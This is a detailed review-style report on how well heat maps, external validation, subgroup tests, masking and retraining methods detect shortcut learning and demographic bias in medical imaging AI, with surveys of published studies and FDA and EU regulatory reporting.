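The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models and says each clinician saw one of them. The first always gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the X-ray had been processed with a particular filter. In the registration, the researchers hypothesized that biased models would lower accuracy and that heat maps would partly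 restore it.

The heat maps for the biased models were meant to make the bias obvious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that, for the pneumonia model, the researchers showed the heat map of a network they had trained to predict age. The map highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* and The Hospitalist report the results with AI.

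| Model | Estimates alone | Estimates with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity.

The 2.2-point improvement with heat maps was not statistically significant, but a modest benefit is still possible. Each group made at most about 2,000 assessments with the biased model, counting three diagnoses for each of three patients. If all these assessments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 points, but the real interval is probably wider because each clinician made several assessments. Heat maps might have restored anywhere from none to nearly half of the lost accuracy. The 1.5-point benefit of heat maps with the standard model could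 also be due to chance.

This is still strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model, because the maps were far easier to interpret than most real ones would be. The University of Michigan notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Clinicians in this trial had that opportunity and mostly did not benefit from it.

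Better preparation might have helped the participants, two-thirds of whom did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie. Radiologists might also have understood the maps better than the participants, who were the clinicians who treat these patients. But the participants were answering an online survey, and an editorial published with the trial warns that time pressure in a real hospital would probably make such errors worse.

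The trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which does not measure how many clinicians noticed the bias. Some may have seen that the map highlighted the spine and still let the high estimate influence them. Even a clinician who ignored the estimate would only be as accurate as they were without AI.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Readers can rely too much on AI even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced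 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A model that relies on a shortcut could mislead readers in the same way, because it may be right for most patients and gain readers' trust before it fails on an unusual one.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared correct and incorrect explanations, shown alongside AI advice that was right or wrong. Correct explanations misled users into agreeing with wrong advice, and explanations with many inaccuracies lowered performance when the advice was right. The first effect is a particular problem for finding shortcuts, because a map can highlight a real abnormality even if the model's answer depended on something else.

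*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, who disliked heat maps and made mistakes with them. Participants saw eight types of explanation, each with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. They rated heat maps 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation. They preferred a box around the abnormality and a written report, a combination they rated 4.18.

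Half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses, and participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps. Even with the combination of explanations they preferred, 32% of their answers were false and 20% were partly false. The survey included only two diagnoses for each type of explanation, so the ranking may partly reflect how difficult those X-rays were. Only about four participants were radiologists. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can make many errors with an explanation they like than that one type of explanation is safer than another.

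Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that actually performed poorly on new data. It had done well on test images from its original source, but was right for only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The 94 participants, who were radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and radiography students, checked X-rays of arms and hands for signs of injury or disease, first without AI help, then with a Grad-CAM heat map, and finally with the model's answer and its confidence.

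The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. It also did not help students with images that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the model fell during the survey, so they may have realised that it was unreliable. Each participant saw only three examinations. Rainey and colleagues did not investigate whether a shortcut caused the model's errors.

A suspicious heat map can also lead readers to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that the AI model identified correctly. Eight radiologists first judged it benign. When they saw the case again two weeks later with the model's help, seven thought the model was focusing on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This is only one case, and the researchers selected it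 because it was controversial. But suspicious maps are probably common, because Grad-CAM's brightest spot often falls outside the radiologists' outline even when the diagnosis is correct.

### Different explanations reveal different errors

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance with explanations. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as they should. The review covers medical AI in general and counts almost anything intended to clarify a model's advice as an explanation, so its totals do not show how well heat maps work.

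*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or example images improved both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

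Whether an explanation reveals an error depends on the type of error as well as the type of explanation. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about a system that determines how far a cancer has spread. Explanations of individual lesions helped them find errors in lesion detection, but not errors in how the system used the lesions to assign a stage. A more abstract display exposed some errors in the overall decision, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret and not very useful. They most trusted a third format, which resembled their own clinical reasoning. A developer who relies on clinicians' preferences may therefore choose an explanation that hides the relevant errors.

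Written explanations can help too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, with its mistakes left in. They were most accurate when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. But better average accuracy does not show that they could recognise a biased model. A language model's written reasoning could describe real signs of disease even if its answer came from a shortcut.

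### One patient or a thousand

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians, and developers might do better with the same heat maps. A clinician who sees highlighted bones in one 84-year-old cannot tell whether the model is biased, the map is inaccurate or this patient is unusual. A developer could make maps for a thousand patients, notice that the bones stand out mainly in those over 80, and then test whether age affects the score. DeGrave and colleagues worked this way when they used heat maps to choose which parts of COVID-19 X-rays to edit. But they were experts who already suspected a shortcut, so their success does not show that a typical developer would find one.

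Adebayo and colleagues' experiment does not show that clinicians would miss every shortcut. A radiologist who knows where a disease appears has a reason to question a highlighted shoulder, whereas a participant judging dog photographs may have no comparable expertise. But medical knowledge can also falsely reassure a reader. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists defined explainability partly as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features. A reader who expects this may accept any map that highlights the lungs. Senior radiologists in the survey named bias in training data as a main concern, but the researchers left for future work whether explanations can reveal it.

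The two jobs also call for different levels of suspicion. A developer who wrongly suspects a shortcut loses some time on further tests, so a method with many false alarms may still be useful. A clinician who wrongly rejects the model's answer may miss a cancer, as seven of the eight radiologists did in the ultrasound case. In Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers who compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines, calls the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". His statement is about clinical use, so it doesn't settle whether developers can use the same maps to form hypotheses.

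In a better test of the developer's job, researchers would give medical AI developers a mixture of biased and unbiased models without telling them which were which. The developers would need time to examine many images and change suspected cues, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as missed shortcuts. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test.

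## Tests of behaviour that need no explanation

A developer who cannot tell from heat maps whether a model relies on a shortcut can test the model directly. The simplest tests measure its errors at another hospital or in one group of patients. Others hide part of each image, or retrain the model to see what changes. Some of these tests can detect the effect of a cue that nobody suspected, but they rarely show what the cue is.

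### What a drop at another hospital proves

Most radiology models do worse on images from a new source. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, could compare internal and external performance directly in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on average on external data, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

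A clear drop shows that the internal result overstated how well the model would do at the new site. The drop may have causes other than a shortcut, because hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their chest X-ray datasets in both disease rates and images.

Ordinary mistakes in testing can also produce a drop in performance. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens eye photographs for 15 diseases. Its internal AUC was 0.95 to 0.99, but it classified only 64.7% of 68 clinic cases correctly. AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the contrast looks worse than it is. But the researchers had split their data by image rather than by patient, so photographs of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.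 When they kept patients separate in another experiment, the average AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934 and the F1 score from 0.931 to 0.623. The share of healthy cases also differed, at 21% of the internal test images and 51% of the clinic cases.

Comparing several measures can narrow down the causes of a drop in performance. If sick patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients, a change in disease rates alone leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, although it can change accuracy. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a model on smartphone photographs, in which a different diagnosis was the most common. Balanced accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right averaged across diagnoses, fell by 14.6 percentage points. Different disease rates alone could not have caused this, so the lesions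 or the photographs must have differed too. The AUC fell by only 0.046, which suggests that the model still ranked lesions fairly well but its scores had shifted, so more of its final answers were wrong.

A hospital that monitors only a model's outputs has less information about why they change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in the images and a change in disease rates can shift the scores in similar ways, and proposes software to tell the two apart. Even if the software correctly attributes a shift to the images, someone still has to find out what changed in them and whether the model relied on it.

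Some external datasets cannot provide a fair test. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested models on data from three sources. The masses were malignant in 36 of 78 cases at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. Any estimate of specificity on iCAD would be based on only two benign masses.

### How many diseased patients a subgroup test needs

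A subgroup test compares a model's error rates between groups of patients, and small groups make it unreliable. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 come from Black patients, and ten of those 100 patients have the disease. If the model finds eight of the ten, its sensitivity for Black patients is 80%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity p is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

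where n is the number of diseased patients in the group, not the number of all patients. For eight out of ten, the upper limit would be 105%, which is impossible. The table therefore uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples.

| Diseased patients in the group | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity | Group size if 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 100 |
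| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 500 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 4,000 |

With only ten diseased patients in a group, a developer can't tell whether the model misses half of the group's cases or almost none. Comparing two groups takes even more data, because the sensitivity estimates for both groups are uncertain. A developer needs about 1,100 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 80% and 75%. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 11,000 patients per group.

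Few datasets are large enough to compare a model's performance across patient groups reliably. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examined models that read heart ultrasounds. For one model, the confidence interval for balanced accuracy was 21.1 percentage points wide for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points wide for the other groups. An interval 100 points wide includes every possible score, so it gives no information about the model's accuracy. *KAISEN* (2026) found the same problem in models that predict clinical risk without images. Its median subgroup had 308 test patients, and even with 500 in each group, the chance of detecting a five-point fairness gap was only 9%.

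A gap that is not statistically significant is poor evidence that a model treats groups equally. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the conclusion for a very small group depends mostly on whether the tester starts by assuming that the model is fair or unfair, because there will hardly ever be enough evidence to reject either assumption.

Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level on a fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for medical imaging, is meant to account for this when it compares groups.

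### Why a real gap may not come from a shortcut

Differences in case mix can by themselves produce a gap in sensitivity between groups, as Bernhardt and colleagues argued in the dispute over underdiagnosis. Suppose a model finds 95% of large collections of fluid around the lung and 70% of small ones, whatever the patient's age. If 60% of older patients' collections are large but only 30% of younger patients' are, its sensitivity is 85% for older patients and 77.5% for younger ones. The model doesn't use age, but it still misses a larger share of younger patients' collections.

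Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose data differ, so equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. They recommend also comparing the groups after weighting patients to make the groups more alike. In the example, giving both age groups the same mix of large and small collections would remove the gap. Glocker and colleagues did something similar when they resampled their test sets by age and disease.

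Weighting can correct only for recorded differences. If sicker patients from one group were more likely to enter the dataset, both the simple and the weighted comparison can be misleading unless the researchers know how the selection worked. Label bias is even harder to address. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls it "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, and suggests that investigating it may require a dedicated experiment.

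### Hiding the region that shows the disease

Masking tests require the tester to know where the disease should be, but not which shortcut to look for. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues hid the relevant region of each image and tested whether networks could still classify the image. They hid the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 1,345 eye photographs from Chákṣu, a glaucoma dataset.

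For each dataset, researchers trained networks on five versions of the images: complete, with the region removed, with a rectangular box around the region removed, with only the region kept, and with only the box kept. The X-ray networks did well on all five versions. For fluid around the lung, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 when the training and test images had the same masking. Even when the box, which covers much of the chest, was removed, the lowest AUC for any of the five medical conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia.

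The researchers also tested the networks they had trained on complete X-rays. In the 2024 preprint of *Mask of Truth*, these networks detected fluid around the lung much better without the lungs in the image (AUC 0.86) than with only the lungs (0.47). With only the box, their AUC was 0.91.

An AUC above 0.5 on chest images with the lungs masked out does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because signs of disease can remain. Fluid collects around the lung, so some of it may lie outside the masked outline. An enlarged heart is still visible between the lungs, and a lung-shaped hole reveals the shape of the lung. Covering the lungs with a box removes much of this evidence, so an AUC above 0.5 on those images is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

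The image outside the lungs can also reveal a patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which all help predict disease. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and beam direction had an AUC of 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. These figures are a fairer baseline than 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, and the networks given only images without the lungs still scored higher.

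Training a network on masked images shows that those images contain useful cues, but a network trained on complete images might not use them. Testing the ordinary network on masked images comes closer to measuring whether it relies on those cues. However, that network was not trained on images with large black areas, so missingness bias may explain part of its failure on images that show only the lungs.

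Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. In those without the region, the resident found only two of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease, although only one person read the images, and a network might detect real signs that doctors overlook. Hemelings and colleagues (2021) had also obtained good results on eye photographs without the optic disc, but presented this as detecting glaucoma "beyond the optic disc", not as a bias.

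On the Chákṣu photographs, the AUC was 0.68 for complete images, 0.78 for the disc alone, 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 without the box. One would expect these results from a model without a shortcut, but a shortcut can also lie inside the disc region. When the researchers enlarged the visible area slightly in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. They suspect that the networks use the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. The evidence is indirect, because cutting out the disc makes its size unusually obvious.

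The X-ray networks also did poorly on ChestX-ray14. Those trained without the lungs or the box had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, as expected if their cues were specific to PadChest. But networks trained on the lungs alone did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60, so the drop alone does not show that a network relied on shortcuts.

### Making a model encode age more or less strongly

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, called ShorT, for testing whether a recorded attribute causes unequal errors. The method varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute and checks whether fairness changes too.

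For fluid around the lung, the researchers used ChestX-ray14 and tested the effect of age. They added a second output to the network, which predicted the patient's age from the same internal values as the diagnosis. They multiplied this output's influence on the rest of the network by a chosen number. A positive number made the network encode age more strongly, a negative number less strongly, and zero gave an ordinary diagnostic model. They trained 125 models, using 25 numbers with five random starting points each.

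They measured encoding, as Yang and colleagues later did, by how well a new final layer could predict the attribute. With an ordinary model, this layer predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average. They measured unfairness by how steeply each model's error rates changed with age. They then calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

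The researchers repeated the experiment after removing some patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease. They also ran it on a skin model that recognised acne. A positive correlation in the table means models that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
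|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid, biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid, balanced | About 0 | −0.12 | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | No |

The results for fluid are consistent with models using age as a shortcut when trained on the biased data. They also confirm that how strongly a model encodes age is a poor measure of how much it relies on age. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age with the balanced data and 47% with the biased data.

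In a separate test on CheXpert, how strongly models encoded race had a correlation of 0.47 with how unequal their errors were in detecting an enlarged heart. Some of the fairer models matched the ordinary model's AUC.

Brown and colleagues conclude that most of the acne model's unequal errors probably had a cause other than a shortcut, such as acne looking different in older patients. This is possible, but the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Only one of the two correlations is statistically significant, which is weak evidence that they differ.

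ShorT provides better evidence of reliance than the correlations that Yang and colleagues found, because the researchers changed the encoding on purpose. But suppressing age may also suppress signs of disease that resemble ageing, which could change the error rates. The method requires each patient's age or race and enough computing power to train many models. Its result describes a training procedure and its data, so a hospital could not use the method to test a finished model it had bought.

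### ShortKit-ML and its false alarms

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many existing tests in one software package. The package takes a model's embeddings (the lists of internal values the model computes from each image), the diagnoses, and a recorded attribute such as sex. It tests whether the embeddings contain information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains. It therefore mostly measures whether the model encodes the attribute, and the researchers warn that a positive result does not show that the model relies on it.

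The evaluation covered 13 detectors, including classifiers that predict the attribute, clustering methods and measures of unequal predictions. It used 2,000 images and seven networks for CheXpert, and about 1,500 images and four networks for MIMIC-CXR. The table shows how many detectors flagged a shortcut, by network.

| Dataset | Attribute | All 13 detectors | Without the three that always raised false alarms |
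|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5–6 | 2–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age, race | 5 | 2–3 of 10 |

The last column excludes three detectors that reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that had none. One looks for a main direction of difference between groups, another for small sets of values that can predict the attribute, and the third for unequal rates of positive predictions. For MIMIC-CXR, the paper gives 2–3 for sex and 2 for age and race, but its detailed results for one network, MedSigLIP, add up to 4 and 3, respectively.

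Even these adjusted counts are probably too high. A fourth detector, based on frequency analysis, always raised a false alarm when the artificial embeddings had 512 values, and at least one of the X-ray networks produces 768. Without this detector, only one clustering method still flagged age and race in MIMIC-CXR for three of the four networks. (A fifth, geometric detector failed in the same way from 256 values upwards, but it never flagged the X-ray data.)

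Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between detectors. On artificial data, requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. No MIMIC-CXR result in the table reaches seven, even counting the unreliable detectors.

The researchers also suggest that disagreement shows how a network encodes an attribute. Their simple classifiers detected sex in most networks but never race, and they take this as a sign that race is encoded in a more complex way. However, Kim and colleagues predicted race from chest X-ray foundation models using a simple classifier, so the small samples or the detection threshold may explain the failure to detect race.

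### Finding a cue that nobody listed

The tests differ most in whether they can react to a cue that is missing from the developer's list.

| Test | What it requires | Can it react to an unlisted cue? | What it reveals about the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| External test | Diagnosed images from another source | Yes, if the cue works differently there | Nothing directly |
| Subgroup test | Group labels and enough diseased patients | Only if the cue affects the groups unequally | Which patients it harms |
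| Masking | Outlines of the relevant region | Yes, if the cue lies at least partly outside it | A rough location |
| ShorT | Attribute labels and the ability to retrain | No | Whether a listed attribute affects fairness |
| ShortKit-ML | Attribute labels and embeddings | No | Whether the model encodes a listed attribute |

ShorT and ShortKit-ML share this limit with G-AUDIT and with image edits that change a chosen attribute. External tests and masking have an advantage over heat maps because they can reveal a problem even when nobody recognises the cue. The result of an external test can change because of differences in blur or scanner noise that no heat map would show clearly. But a heat map might highlight a cue that works at every hospital, such as a chest drain, which an external test could miss.

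A developer cannot tell from a failed test what to repair. Achara and colleagues note that when a method finds a group of images with a high error rate, the errors could come from one shortcut, from several, or from a lack of clear signs of disease in the images. Explanations can then suggest what to test next, as they did in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study.

Sourget and colleagues had mixed success with this approach. After the masking tests, they used SHAP to look for what the X-ray networks were using. In one image, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. A developer could check whether the network relies on pacemakers by comparing its scores for similar patients with and without one. In an image without the lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge that the researchers could see no reason for the network to use.

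## Surveys of what is checked before clinical use

Testing a model at another hospital or in separate groups of patients can reveal bias without a heat map. Several surveys have counted how often published studies and regulators' public records include such tests, or any check of an explanation. These counts may understate how much testing is done, because developers may not report every test they run.

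### Published tests of commercial products

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies, published between 2010 and November 2024, that externally tested a total of 252 radiology AI products. Of these studies, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity, but only 83 gave the product's results for separate groups. Seventy-seven studies, or 14% of the 545, gave both the separate results and the number of patients in each group.

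| Attribute | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with results by group | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to give results by group. *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, a September 2026 press release from Asia Research News, describes all 545 studies as having demographic data, but the paper's figure is 392.

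Walston and colleagues calculate how much an overall result can hide. If a product's sensitivity is S for all patients, and a group makes up a share x of them, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x.

Studies of one chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. If all the missed cases were women, sensitivity would be 100% for men and 66% for women. Asian patients made up 14% of a typical dataset, which is less than the 16% of cases missed, so sensitivity for them could be zero. These figures are arithmetical limits, not estimates of the product's performance, and they assume that each group's share of patients with disease equals its share of all patients.

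Many of the datasets are also too small for anyone to calculate useful subgroup results later. For products that detect tuberculosis, comparing sensitivity between men and women takes about 140 patients of each sex with the disease, by the review's estimate, assuming a sensitivity near 90%. Of 21 datasets, 14 probably had too few. One had 5,887 patients, but only 0.3%, about 18, had tuberculosis. Even 140 patients of each sex are only enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points, between 95% and 85%. By the same formula, detecting a gap of five points would take about 560 of each sex.

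One researcher designed and carried out the review, which may have affected which studies it included. It also counts only demographic groups, so it does not show how often studies compared scanners or hospitals. Walston and colleagues suggest that hospitals that do not record patients' demographics also test the product on a benchmark dataset that includes them.

### How researchers validate explanations

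*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review published by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues in May 2026, covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. All used radiological images, such as CT, MRI and mammograms, and focused on explaining a model. Of these studies, 305 relied on methods that explain a finished model, most often by visualisation. The table shows how the studies validated their explanations. Some studies count in more than one category.

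| Validation of the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| By experts or users | 104 |
| By mixed methods | 74 |
| By quantitative metrics | 10 |
| Against clinical knowledge | 8 |
| None reported | 178 |

Almost half of the studies reported no validation. The most common kind of validation was judgement by experts or users, which is a weak check for shortcuts because a biased model can produce a plausible explanation map. Deletion and randomisation tests, which compare a map with the model, would count as quantitative metrics. Some of the 74 mixed studies may also have included them.

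The true share of unvalidated explanations is probably higher, because the review excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, and papers that add one or two heat maps as an illustration are unlikely to have tested them. Only 65 of the 371 studies shared their code, so other researchers could rarely run the missing tests.

### What regulators publish about devices

Of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 reached the US market through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This route requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it does not require new clinical evidence for every device. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions, and researchers have used these summaries to count what manufacturers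 report.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the test patients, and 127 (18.4%) reported the study sites. Sixty (8.7%) gave results for subgroups: 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone. Among the summaries that gave the size of the test sample, the median was 300, which is too small for most subgroup comparisons.

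Reporting has improved, however. Among devices cleared before 2021, 2.5% of summaries gave subgroup results, compared with 19.3% among later ones.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed up to August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, reported that none had been done for 218, and lacked this information for the other 180. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 145 (29%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) on age subgroups.

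These shares look much better than those of Lin and colleagues, partly because they leave out devices without a clinical study. Of all 903 devices, the shares are 16% and 13%. Windecker and colleagues also seem to have counted descriptions of the subgroups as well as results for them.

A test may have been run even if no figure for it was published. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA does not publish most of the information in manufacturers' applications. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may be incomplete. The surveys therefore show what a hospital can learn from the public record before buying a product, but not what the FDA's reviewers saw.

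Clinical trials fill few of these gaps. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in 2026, found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. Of the 34 trials across all specialties, 27% reported any subgroup analysis and three reported race or ethnicity, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a separate review of 717 radiology devices, of which 33 had been tested prospectively and 56 had been tested with a human user.

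For *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the package inserts of all 20 radiology AI products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None of the inserts gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three gave them by scanner manufacturer.

### What the rules ask for

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The text, as reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, recommends addressing bias throughout a device's life. One way is to collect evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, for example by race, ethnicity, sex and age. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

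The FDA can require more of a particular device. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* describes how the agency authorised a new type of device in 2026, an AI system that assesses burns, and required a subgroup analysis along with other tests. But Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA approval nor the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, means that a product is unbiased for particular groups.

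The EU AI Act treats AI in diagnostic medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, and to examine the data for possible bias. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. It also requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Fotopoulos and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's opaque models can meet this transparency requirement.

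As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the regulation postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

An amendment already in force widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make audits easier, because privacy law is one obstacle to collecting the records of race or ethnicity that subgroup tests need.

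The AI Act's role may still change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for these products.

No FDA or EU rule appears to require heat maps or accept them as proof that a model does not rely on a shortcut. A manufacturer might offer a heat map to help users interpret an output, but Article 13 does not prescribe a method. Some approved products display heat maps. One of the Japanese products, from Fujifilm, uses them to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, but the studies behind its approval measured how accurately the software and the doctors using it found disease.

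### A scorecard for device explanations

FDA scientists have proposed a standard way to report the quality of a device's explanations. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026) describes a scorecard with four criteria and applies the first three to heat maps of 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain a lesion. The paper states that it does not represent FDA policy.

| Criterion | What it measures | Test in the case study |
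|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similarity of the maps when the image changes slightly | Lower X-ray dose; rotated image |
| Plausibility | Agreement with the known or expert-marked disease | Overlap with the lesion |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Agreement with what drives the model's output | Randomised parameters; hidden regions |
| Usefulness | Effect on the user's speed or accuracy | None |

The case study compared Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect on the output, with Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps. Ablation-CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. The explanation maps changed noticeably with dose and rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Some rotations were large, up to 50 degrees in one example, so this was a harsher test than a patient's small movements would be.

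The scorecard has no pass marks, so manufacturers would have to set and justify them for each use. Its criteria have a fixed order, and an explanation should pass the first three before clinicians test its usefulness. This order saves clinicians' time but is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. The paper gives the example of a flawed model that relies on patient information in the background of the image. A correct map of that model would have high fidelity and low plausibility, so evaluators would reject it at the second step, even though it is the map a developer most needs to see. The scorecard may put plausibility before fidelity because it is intended for explanations shown to clinicians. A developer looking for bias would do better to test fidelity first and treat a faithful but implausible map as a warning about the model.

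### Evidence from devices already in use

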